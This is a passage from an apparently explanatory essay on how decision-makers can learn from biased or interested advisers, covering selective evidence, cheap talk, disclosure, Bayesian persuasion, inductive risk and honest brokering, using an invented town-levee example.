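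Suppose a policy has an even chance of working. Each study of it independently comes out favourable 70 percent of the time if the policy works and 30 percent if it doesn't. An advocate gives a council three favourable studies.

If those are the only studies anyone has done, each one multiplies the odds that the policy works by 7/3. Together they raise the odds from even to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 percent.

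Now suppose there are ten studies, and the advocate has room for three and shows only favourable ones. If the policy works, the chance that at least three of the ten are favourable is 99.8 percent. If it doesn't work, the chance is still 61.7 percent, by luck. The advocate can usually find three favourable studies whether or not the policy works, so seeing them raises the odds that it works only to 99.8 to 61.7, a probability of about 62 percent.

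An advocate who had room for all ten and still showed only three must have had seven unfavourable ones. In that case the policy almost certainly doesn't work:

| How the three studies reached the council | Chance that the policy works |
|---|---|
| They are the only studies | 93 percent |
| An advocate with room for three picked them from ten | 62 percent |
| An advocate with room for ten showed every favourable one | 3 percent |

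The council has the same three accurate documents in each case, and it usually won't know how many other studies exist. If it thought, before seeing the documents, that the advocate was equally likely to have three studies or ten, it should settle on about 68 percent, which is much closer to 62 than to 93. An advocate with ten studies is far more likely to find three favorable ones than an advocate with only three, so receiving three favorable studies suggests that there were ten.

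In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each good point in a one-sided speech, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more points to come. Another commenter added that people usually present their best arguments first, so a weak opening is already a bad sign. The council can read the levee study the same way, by asking whether its case is stronger than the best one a clever analyst could have made for a bad levee.

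Yudkowsky warns readers not to use this reasoning to dismiss whatever they dislike. If the cleverest arguer in the world says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Someone who already opposes the levee has probably heard most of the arguments against it, and shouldn't assume that the mayor's study is hiding new ones. The danger of being misled is greatest for people who are new to a subject and have heard only one side.

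Real analysts are rarely as rigid as the clever arguer. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky on the same website, points out that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition and then look for reasons. It attributes the bias to how they check those reasons, stopping early if they like the result and continuing if they don't. This fits Majone's defence of reasons found after a conclusion. A reader of *The Bottom Line* gave a numerical example in which an analyst tentatively writes down 65 where an unbiased study would find 45, then lowers the final answer to 55 because of the evidence. That answer is wrong, but it still contains some information about the truth.

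To use such an answer, the council needs to know how strongly the analyst's wishes affected it. The economist Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's essay that what we really want to know is which filters doctors, lawyers, teachers and others typically apply. Economists have mostly approached this by working out which filter a self-interested adviser would choose. Another economist, Guillaume Frechette (2017), sorts the main models by whether the listener can check the adviser's messages and whether the adviser has to commit in advance to a way of reporting:

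| Model | Can the listener check the message? | Is the adviser bound in advance? | Example from the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No | An engineer gives an opinion on the levee's height |
| Disclosure | Yes | No | A pump company shows its test certificate or keeps it in a drawer |
| Bayesian persuasion | No, but the adviser can't misreport | Yes | A builder pays for a public soil test and has to accept the result |

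### Opinions nobody can check

Suppose the right height for a levee is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 feet. An engineer knows the right height, but the council doesn't. The council wants to build to exactly that height, while the engineer wants to build half a foot higher, perhaps because people blame engineers for floods but not for how a levee looks.

If the council took the engineer's figures literally, the engineer would add half a foot to each of them. The council would learn to subtract half a foot, the engineer would start adding a whole foot, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that vague advice can survive where exact advice can't. In this example, the engineer can credibly give three kinds of advice:

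| The engineer's advice | Right height | What the council builds |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 1 ft 4 in | 8 in |
| "Medium" | 1 ft 4 in to 4 ft 8 in | 3 ft |
| "High" | 4 ft 8 in to 10 ft | 7 ft 4 in |

The engineer now has no reason to cheat. If the right height is 1 foot, the engineer would like 18 inches. Reporting "low" leads to a levee 10 inches shorter than the engineer wants, but reporting "medium" leads to one 18 inches taller, so the engineer truthfully reports "low."

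To find the general limit, we can rescale the heights to run from 0 to 1 and let *b* be how much more the adviser wants than the decision-maker. At the border between two ranges, the adviser must like both messages equally, which requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *L*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, the maximum number of different messages the adviser can send is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

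Half a foot on a ten-foot scale makes *b* equal to 0.05. The expression is then 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the engineer can use at most three messages, and the borders between them fall at 2/15 and 7/15 of the scale. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the engineer can't use even two. An engineer who wants 2.5 feet more than the council therefore can't tell it anything, and the council will build 5 feet whatever the engineer recommends.

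If the engineer says "low", the council can narrow the right height to a 16-inch range, whereas "high" leaves more than half the scale possible. The council therefore learns most when the engineer recommends a low levee, which engineers don't usually want.

A decision-maker can learn from analysis written to persuade only if they and the analyst share some interest. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. The answers are useless because every applicant claims to be good. The engineer and the council do share an interest, because although they disagree about half a foot of levee height, neither wants a one-foot levee where the town needs a nine-foot one.

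The lost detail hurts both the council and the engineer. With three messages, the levee is about a foot away from the right height on average, compared with 2.5 feet if the council gets no advice. If the council let the engineer choose, every levee would be only half a foot too high. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that handing over the decision often works better than asking for advice when the disagreement is small. But the council has to be sure that the disagreement is small, and an engineer who wanted to make the decision would say it was small even if it wasn't.

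In Sobel and Crawford's model, the council knows the engineer's bias exactly. A real council has to guess, and will misread the advice if it guesses wrong. The engineer in the model also faces no penalty for lying, whereas a real one who recommends nine feet where three would do may lose a licence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying, which lets advisers convey more information, though they still exaggerate. The council can't always protect itself by doing its own research. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that an adviser's messages may become less informative when the listener has another source.

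### Facts an adviser can hide but not forge

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied advisers who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Suppose a company wants to sell the town a flood pump. A laboratory has issued a certificate scoring the pump from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the company can show the certificate or withhold it.

If the council assumed that a silent company had an average pump, scoring 5.5, then every company with a 6 or better would show its certificate. The silent companies' pumps would then score 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates too. That would leave scores of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so companies with a 3 would come forward, and then those with a 2. In the end the council can assume that any silent company's pump scored 1. It learns every score even though all the companies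 are trying to impress it and none of them has to disclose anything.

The argument fails if the council isn't sure that the company has a certificate. Suppose half of all companies never had their pumps tested. By the same reasoning, companies with scores of 5 or more disclose them, while those with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent, like the untested ones. The council's best guess at a silent company's score is then about 4.6, so the bad pumps look better than they are.

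This is roughly what happened with the levee study. The council didn't know that the analyst had calculated totals for a 1 percent flood risk. If it had known, it would have asked for them, and it would have inferred from a refusal that they looked bad for the levee. A policy study can leave out many things, such as other discount rates, other models or the farms downstream, and readers can't suspect an omission they haven't thought of.

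The council also has to know what the company wants it to decide. This is obvious when the company is selling a pump. But a consultant who keeps quiet about the soil might be helping either the levee builders or the people who want the buyout, so the council can't tell which option the missing fact would hurt. Disclosure may also take money or effort, in which case silence may mean only that a fact wasn't worth proving. Finally, the council has to be suspicious enough of silence. If it keeps assuming that an undisclosed score is average, it will overpay for bad pumps, and companies will have no reason to disclose low scores.

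### Choosing a test that will probably pass

An adviser who has to publish every result can still choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but can decide which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run.

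If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone without an investigation and convicts only those 30 after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a test that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without lying or hiding anything, even though the judge knew how the test worked and why the prosecutor chose it. A builder who wants the levee contract could choose a soil test in the same way. If the council thought there was a 30 percent chance that the ground was firm enough, and needed a 50 percent chance to build, the builder could choose a test that would lead the council to approve the levee 60 percent of the time.

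The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's test. Acquitting everyone would have been correct in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70. A perfect test would have made all 100 verdicts correct. On average, a fully rational audience can't be worse off for listening to a persuader, but it may be no better off.

When the prosecutor's test points to innocence, the defendant is certainly innocent, but when it points to guilt, the judge is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it is fairly general for results against the persuader to be conclusive and results in the persuader's favour to be only just strong enough to persuade, much as the engineer's "low" was more precise than "high". They also note that even a little more information about the defendants the test pointed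 to as guilty would help the judge.

A judge who insisted on 90 percent certainty would do better still. The prosecutor would then need a test that implicated only about three innocent people, and the judge would decide about 97 cases in 100 correctly. But to keep to that standard, the judge would have to acquit even a defendant who was 80 percent likely to be guilty.

The trick also requires the prosecutor to know the judge's starting belief. If the judge thinks that 25 percent of defendants are guilty, not 30, the same test raises the probability of guilt only to about 44 percent, and the judge never convicts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) works out which tests are safest when the prosecutor doesn't know this starting belief.

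The biggest assumption is that the persuader can't distort or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it by pointing out that American prosecutors must hand over important evidence that helps the accused, and that drug companies must submit a trial's design to the Food and Drug Administration before running it. Even if the persuader can hide the result, doing so doesn't help when everyone knows which test was run and can check whatever they are shown, for the same reason it didn't help the pump companies. Policy analysis often doesn't meet this condition. The council doesn't know how many flood models the analyst tried before choosing one, and if the analyst tried ten, the council is again seeing only selected results.

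Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbying group that pays for a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The group's ideal policy is a mixture of what would be best for society and a fixed goal of its own. In their model, the group should pay for a study that reveals everything if it gives more than half the weight to society's interest, and for no study if it gives less. It never gains by paying for a slanted one. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended readers may not be fully rational, that the industry may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that its goals may differ from those in the model. If readers discount these studies too little, the council should be more suspicious than it is inclined to be.

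### Two advocates or one neutral analyst?

If one advocate hides half the facts, a second hired to argue the other side may reveal them. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between two fully informed parties with opposed interests can bring out all the relevant information, even if each conceals whatever hurts its own case. The decision-maker doesn't have to work out what an advocate has left out, because one side or the other will want to disclose each fact. Yudkowsky describes courts as working on the same theory, that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one.

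Dewatripont and Tirole went further in *Advocates* (1999), arguing that two advocates may find more information than a single neutral analyst would. In an earlier Oxford lecture, published as *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), Tirole had considered how governments produce information for decisions. The argument in *Advocates* is about effort, and an invented example from the town shows how it works.

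Suppose the council is choosing between a levee, a buyout and waiting. There may be strong evidence for the levee and, independently, for the buyout. Searching for either kind of evidence costs $10,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The council acts on the evidence if only one kind is found, and waits if both or neither are found. It can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay for the analysis only on its final decision.

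A neutral analyst's bonus has to depend on the council acting, because an analyst who was paid when the council waited could earn the bonus by doing nothing. An analyst who looks for one kind of evidence will earn it 40 percent of the time. Looking for both kinds raises this only to 48 percent, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search costs another $10,000 and adds only 8 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if the bonus is at least $125,000. At that bonus, the council would pay an average of $60,000 for $20,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would make the second search worthwhile, since it wouldn't increase the analyst's chance of being paid.

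Now suppose the council hires one advocate for the levee and another for the buyout, and each gets a bonus only if their own side wins. An advocate wins only by finding something when the other doesn't, which happens 24 percent of the time if both search. A bonus of just under $42,000 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the council pays $20,000 on average for both searches.

This neutral analyst cares only about money. Many real analysts would do both searches for a salary because they take pride in their work, and paying them for particular decisions might well weaken that pride. Few governments pay for analysis this way, but a lobbyist who loses clients after a defeat is in much the same position as the advocates.

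The result also depends on the council's promise about pay. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to paying according to the outcome. Kartik and colleagues found that without that promise, an expert may gather less evidence when others are also gathering it, so a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. The economist Robert Dur likewise found that competition makes political advisers less willing to produce information. But in his model, the policymaker still prefers a political adviser to a private consultant at the same price, as long as the adviser isn't too biased.

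Adding advisers doesn't always help a decision-maker, even when those advisers already have their facts. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), the effect depends on what costs the advisers money. If hiding or falsifying facts is expensive, each adviser reveals more when the others do. If proving facts is expensive, each may leave that to the others, and the decision-maker can end up worse off than with fewer advisers.

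Competition between experts has helped decision-makers more in laboratory experiments than some theory predicts. *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people heard from two competing experts without knowing which of them had a reason to tell the truth. The statements helped people make better decisions, although cheap-talk models predict that such statements should be useless. Participants may have noticed something in the statements that the models leave out, but it is unclear whether real juries and councils could do the same.

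Competition works less well when one side is richer. *Information gatekeepers* (2011) models two adversaries who pay to collect evidence. When one adversary's costs rise, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. People in a laboratory behaved much as the model predicted. In the town, the builders can afford a hydrologist far more easily than the farmers downstream. An $18 million levee also pays for much more advocacy than a $1 million warning system, although the warning system may be the better choice.

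Two advocates also can't represent four options. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but that many real problems have more sides and less obvious answers. The levee's advocate and the buyout's advocate will each attack the other's plan, and neither has a reason to mention sirens or piers, though a balanced committee might mention them.

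In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the advocates bring evidence that the council can verify. Opposing forecasts, like the two for President Obama's health care law, are often much harder to check. The council can learn more from what each side admits. If the levee builders' own hydrologist puts the chance of a serious flood at 1 percent a year, the council has more reason to believe that number than if it came from a company that sells sirens.

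## Can an expert adviser be neutral between policies?

The advocates for the levee and the buyout have obvious interests. Suppose the council instead finds an adviser most people would call neutral, a hydrologist who lives in another state, owns nothing near the river and has no opinion about levees. Since the 1950s, a number of philosophers have argued that even this adviser has to make value judgements to answer the council's questions, and that those judgements can favour one policy over another.

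### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used it to argue that values belong to the scientific method itself:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
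4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

In Rudner's example, we want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but we accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence, because a defective buckle does little harm. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project physicists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

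Before Rudner, people had argued that values affect science because scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices. Rudner found these arguments weak because choosing a problem comes before the research, and scientists can try to correct for prejudice. But a scientist with no prejudices would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived and extended the argument. Rudner had written about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis, but Douglas argued that scientists take similar risks much earlier, when they choose methods, record data and interpret results.

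Her main example is a 1978 study by researchers at Dow Chemical of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. They dosed rats for two years and mounted slices of their livers on slides. Pathologists have classified the female rats' slides at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 count couldn't agree and settled the matter by majority vote, after which Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

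The more borderline slides a pathologist calls cancerous, the fewer cancers they will miss and the more false alarms they will raise. It would help if pathologists didn't know which rats had received dioxin, but at the higher doses, where most of the borderline cases were, the livers also showed signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognize.

Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The lowest dose produced no significant increase in tumours, but each group had only 50 female rats. An experiment that small would probably miss one extra cancer per hundred rats, a rate that would mean 10,000 extra cases in a city of a million people. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't, such as the United States.

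Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which someone accepts a claim because they would like it to be true, from an indirect role, in which values affect only how much evidence they demand. She rejects the direct role when scientists are interpreting evidence, so the mayor's wish for a levee is no reason to believe the flood risk is 2 percent. But the danger of people drowning may be a reason to demand very good evidence before telling the council the risk is only 1 percent.

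This distinction is sound but hard to enforce. An analyst who wants the levee can choose 2 percent and say, perhaps sincerely, that underestimating floods is the worse mistake. An outsider who sees only the estimate can't tell which role the analyst's values played.

### How many tumours are enough?

Suppose a factory upstream of the town releases a solvent into the river, and a laboratory gives the solvent to 50 rats. (These figures are invented.) Normally 4 percent of such rats develop liver tumours. If the solvent is harmful, 16 percent will. The laboratory has to choose how many rats with tumours it would take to call the solvent harmful:

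| Rats with tumours needed to call it harmful | Chance of condemning a harmless solvent | Chance of clearing a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32 percent | 1 percent |
| 4 or more | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| 5 or more | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| 6 or more | 1 percent | 17 percent |
| 7 or more | 0.4 percent | 29 percent |

Many scientists would choose five, because by convention they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

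Suppose that, before the experiment, the solvent is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If clearing a harmful solvent would cost $100 million in illness and banning a harmless one would cost the factory $10 million, the laboratory minimizes the average cost of its mistakes by choosing three. If the costs are reversed, it should choose six, and if they are equal, five.

Suppose the laboratory finds tumours in four rats. Scientists who worry more about illness than about the factory will call the solvent harmful, and others will not, even if they all agree on the count. Testing more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites an estimate of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats.

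### Reporting the probability instead

Richard Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He thought scientists should give the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do.

With the assumptions above, four rats with tumours mean a 35 percent chance that the solvent is harmful. If *A* is the cost of a needless ban and *B* the cost of clearing a harmful solvent, a ban has the lower expected cost when that chance is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). This threshold is about 9 percent if illness is the larger cost and 91 percent if the ban is. The laboratory can report the 35 percent without knowing anyone's view of *A* and *B*, and the council can then weigh the two costs and decide whether to ban the solvent.

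Jeffrey also argued that no single verdict could suit everyone who uses it. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor giving it to children needs to be much surer that it is safe than a vet giving it to pet monkeys. If the scientist calls the batch safe or unsafe, the doctor or the vet may get bad advice, but both can use an estimate of the probability that it is safe.

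Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a probability is 35 percent must accept the hypothesis that it is 35 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that the objection was serious and that the difficulties with his own view "may be fatal".

Rudner's objection describes a practical problem. By the time the council gets its probability, someone has made a choice that could change the decision. The laboratory got 35 percent by assuming that the solvent was as likely to be harmful as not. If it had started from a 10 percent chance, it would have got 6 percent. If it had kept the even odds but a pathologist had counted one more borderline slide as a tumour, it would have got 72 percent.

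Advisers also have to present their results in a way that others can use. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that this forces them to make value judgements for practical reasons. For example, if a health department's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" as levels of concern, an adviser whose estimate is 35 percent has to decide which level to choose.

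### Hedging

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) starts from the worry that if experts' values influence their findings, a handful of experts may end up setting goals that elected institutions should set. Betz proposes that scientists weaken their claims until the remaining doubt no longer matters to anyone's decision. Jeffrey wanted scientists to express the doubt as a probability, but Betz also lets them say that something is possible, give a range, or state what follows from each of several assumptions.

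The laboratory could report that pathologists found four or five rats with tumours, depending on how they read one slide, give the result for each count, and say that it can't rule out harm. Betz thinks careful statements of this kind can be as certain as facts everyone relies on, such as the fact that plutonium is toxic.

Douglas (2009) observes in her opening chapter, *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, that there is always a gap between evidence and theory. In a later passage, which Betz quotes, she argues that even scientists who state their uncertainty must decide whether they have described it accurately enough, and that this decision depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. Betz replies that if scientists weaken a claim enough, the remaining doubt is like the doubt about whether the earth is round, which no adviser needs to worry about.

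Betz is probably right that scientists can always find something safe to say, but it may not be very useful. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, including one between saying more, which risks error, and saying less. If the laboratory tells the council only that the solvent may or may not be harmful, the council could have guessed that without any tests on rats. The factory will also probably keep releasing the solvent in the meantime, so a very cautious report can favour one side.

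Betz accepts that scientists may lack the time or ability to find every uncertainty, and treats value-free advice as an ideal to approach. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, similarly defends the rule that scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". *Values Bias and Replicability* gives a scientific reason to try, arguing that when scientists with different values choose different methods, their results become inconsistent. Matthew Brown reports that most specialists on the subject reject the value-free ideal, though they haven't completely settled the matter.

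### Jasanoff and the moving line

Pielke classes the honest broker among the roles that assume science for policy always involves some values. But he also tells experts to choose their role partly by whether an issue resembles his tornado example or his abortion example. In her review for American Scientist, Sheila Jasanoff objects that the line between the two moves as knowledge grows. For example, people once thought of burning carbon as a matter of lifestyle, but climate science has led many to see it as harmful.

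Her example of racial discrimination, which she says biology has shown to be unjustified, is less convincing. Most opponents of discrimination would still oppose it if biologists found some average difference between groups, because they think people deserve fair treatment as individuals. She also suggests that scientists may calm the dispute over embryonic stem cells by reprogramming other cells. That would work by giving both sides a new option, which seems to support Pielke's advice to widen the choice.

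Somebody has to judge where the line is now, and that judgement isn't neutral, even though Pielke can accept that the line moves and say that an adviser needs to know only its current position. If the town's hydrologist treats the buyout as a question of safety rather than a question about what a neighbourhood is worth, experts will have most of the say instead of the residents.

Jasanoff's other main objection is that experts sometimes serve the public by narrowing the choice, as the Warnock committee did in 1984 with its 14-day limit on embryo research. The British government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock and a group that included doctors, lawyers and a theologian to recommend a policy. They accepted that an embryo develops continuously, so biology alone could not determine the limit, but they thought the public needed a definite one.

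Pielke does not say that experts must always widen the options, though this is a good argument against any such rule. The committee did nothing he condemns, since it recommended a limit openly and Parliament remained free to reject it. In 1985 a large majority of MPs voted at an early stage for a bill that would have stopped the research altogether. The bill ran out of time, and Parliament adopted the 14-day limit only in 1990.

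Jasanoff wants experts to be "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who disclose the limits and uncertainty of their knowledge. In the town, such a broker would explain why one flood model gives 1 percent and another gives 2, and might never mention levees. Hydrologists have the knowledge to do this, and it reveals choices of method that Pielke's broker might make before drawing up the table. But a council with two flood models and no list of options still doesn't know what it can do, so it also needs a broker of the kind Pielke describes.

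A broker of scientific alternatives must also decide which ones to include. According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), people with money and connections can almost always find a qualified expert to make a reasonable, highly technical case for the interpretation they want. If the broker includes all of these cases, the best-funded group can fill the report with its own, but if the broker excludes some, their supporters will want an explanation.

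### No list is complete

Policy options raise the same problem. Even if the council had decided on a buyout and only had to choose which of the 200 homes to buy, it would have 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 61 digits. It could also build levees of many heights, raise some houses, or do something nobody has invented yet, so somebody has to reduce the options to a few rows.

Pielke's honest broker is supposed to serve Schattschneider's view of democracy, but Schattschneider wrote that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". If he was right, an adviser who draws up the list of options and then leaves the choice to a council has already used considerable power.

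According to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022), Pielke compares honest brokering to an online travel portal. The comparison is useful partly because of where it fails, since a travel website doesn't show every way of getting to Chicago. It may leave out an airline that won't share its fares, it has to list some flight first, and it probably won't suggest a video call instead of a trip. It still helps travellers because they choose the destination, can sort the flights by price or time, and can check another website.

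The council is in a weaker position than a traveller comparing flights. Its members may disagree about the goal, since some care most about safety and others about keeping the neighbourhood together. Airlines list their own flights, but an option such as raising houses is listed only if an analyst thinks of it. The council also probably can't afford a second study. It can still ask the analyst to sort the options by lives at risk instead of cost, which is an advantage over a report with a single recommendation.

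Bruce Smith objects more broadly in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review of Pielke's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He calls an adviser with no interests, agenda or values "a unicorn". This is a little unfair to Pielke, who says that everyone has biases and that committees should do most of the brokering. But a committee also has to stop listing options at some point, and whoever picks its members affects which options they think of.

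### Thoughtful partisans

Smith recalls a 2003 meeting in Washington where he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to first for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said that lobbyists answered quickly, knew what Congress needed and described both sides fairly, because a lobbyist who gave them false information would lose their trust. Neither director seemed to think that an adviser had to be neutral to be useful, though they were only two people and could presumably check one lobbyist against another.

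According to Dotson, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that no expert has the time, the information or the value-free viewpoint to work out which policy is in the public interest, and that every analysis serves some people's interests more than others'. He therefore wanted analysts to be "thoughtful partisans", who take a side and admit it but don't twist the data. Pielke's issue advocate tries to reduce the options to one, whereas a thoughtful partisan looks for steps that opponents could also accept. Lindblom called the process "mutual adjustment", in which groups bargain and form new coalitions until they find something they can do together, sometimes without any official making a single authoritative decision.

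Taylor Dotson's main example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Massachusetts firms pay fees for using toxic chemicals. Fees alone might lead a firm to hide what it uses or switch to a less familiar chemical that is just as dangerous, so the institute helps firms find affordable, safer substitutes and plan how to adopt them. The institute is partisan because it wants firms to use fewer toxic chemicals, but firms that might have fought a ban have come to support safer chemicals.

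The institute also reduces the problem of inductive risk. In the solvent example, when illness was the larger cost, a ban made sense if the chance of harm was above 9 percent. If the institute finds a substitute that costs the factory $1 million instead of $10 million, the figure falls to about 1 percent. It then hardly matters whether the laboratory found three tumours or five. (The substitute has to be safer, of course, and someone may need to test that on rats too.)

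Dotson doesn't measure how much the institute has reduced toxic chemical use, and accepts that this approach tends to bring small changes. The approach also requires an issue on which the groups can compromise. A cheap substitute can satisfy both a factory and its neighbours, but there is no partial way for the town to remove a family from its house. The farmers downstream have no vote and no analyst, so the other groups could easily reach an agreement at their expense.

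A thoughtful partisan and an honest broker may be less different than they sound. Dotson credits the treaty that protects the ozone layer partly to people who developed substitutes for the harmful chemicals, including engineers whom Greenpeace hired to design a refrigerator without them. Pielke uses the same substitutes as an example of widening the choice. Greenpeace was hardly neutral, but it gave governments an option they might not otherwise have had.

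### Mapping goals as well as options

Pielke's broker sets out several ways to reach the decision-maker's goals. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch argue that advisers should also help people reconsider those goals. Edenhofer was then a co-chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) group that assesses ways to limit climate change. He and Kowarsch say that the group's work already follows their model to some extent.

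They take the idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people can't judge a goal without knowing what it would take to reach it. Suppose a government wants to keep warming below 2 degrees as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidizes renewable energy, and energy companies start burning a lot of plant material. Farmers then clear land to grow more of it, which releases carbon and may raise food prices. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and may even reconsider the 2-degree limit.

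In an assessment of this kind, researchers and the people affected first define the problem and identify any disagreement about it. The researchers then explore several "pathways", each a set of goals with the policies to reach them. They describe the side effects of each pathway and state the value judgements and uncertainties. The public debates the results and politicians decide. Researchers then check the effects of the chosen policy and begin the process again.

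For the town, one pathway might start from the belief that the neighbourhood should survive, and lead to raised houses and sirens. Another might start from the belief that nobody should live where the river can drown them, and lead to a buyout. If the owners turn out to need ten years to move, people who hold the second belief may decide they want sirens too. Edenhofer and Kowarsch hope that people who disagree about values can sometimes support the same measure.

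They recognize that somebody has to choose the pathways, and quote Schattschneider's warning about this. They want policymakers and other affected people to help choose, and the final set to reflect the main competing values. This is better than leaving the choice to one analyst, but somebody still has to decide whom to invite, and the farmers downstream will have a pathway only if someone remembers to include them.

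The work is also hard to carry out. It takes an enormous amount of time and needs economists, natural scientists and philosophers to cooperate, while universities mostly reward research within one field. Researchers know little about what many existing climate policies have achieved, and some governments strongly resist efforts to find out. Politicians and researchers who are sure of the right policy may not want it compared with others. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the effort is worthwhile because policymakers and the public still know too little about their options, and at least some people are willing to learn. That is a reasonable bet for global climate policy, but a town with five part-time councillors probably couldn't afford to map even two pathways.

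The model also doesn't remove inductive risk. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a case study of the model's use at the IPCC, describes it as an attempt to avoid the problem by leaving the final policy choice to policymakers. They can then decide which mistakes they fear most when they compare the pathways, but the model doesn't address the judgements that scientists made while working out what each pathway would do, such as how to read a borderline slide.

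### What is left of neutrality

Advisers can be very nearly neutral about well-established facts, such as the toxicity of plutonium, but they can't be fully neutral where the evidence is uncertain and a mistake could hurt someone. Those are often the questions people most want advice on.

Advisers can still be neutral, to a useful degree, between options already listed. They can hold each option to the same standard of evidence and show how the ranking depends on disputed judgements. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several sets of policies to suit different goals. Whatever its staff think about factories, the laboratory could say, "If you think illness would be ten times as bad as a needless ban, four tumours are enough." Betz, who defends value-free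 science, notes that Douglas, who criticises it, also recommends conditional statements like this. The two would therefore give advisers some of the same advice.

This kind of neutrality covers only the options and values on the list. It doesn't protect anyone whose preferred option the adviser left out, so it matters who drew up the list.

Openness about values can help with the judgements that remain, but it can't reveal all of them. In *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, Mills describes how scientists use trained judgement to decide whether an instrument is working or which curve fits their data. Such judgements aren't arbitrary, and many have little to do with ethics, but outsiders mostly have to trust them. Scientists may not notice some of the choices they make, and a list of every judgement in the flood study would be far too long for the council to read.

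The council mainly needs to know about the judgements that could change its decision. The hydrologist from another state could tell it that the river records fit both 1 percent and 2 percent, and that the main table uses 2 percent because underestimating a flood could cost lives. A councillor who thinks the town can protect those lives more cheaply with sirens can then ask to see the table at 1 percent.

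## What can an analyst do to keep advice useful?

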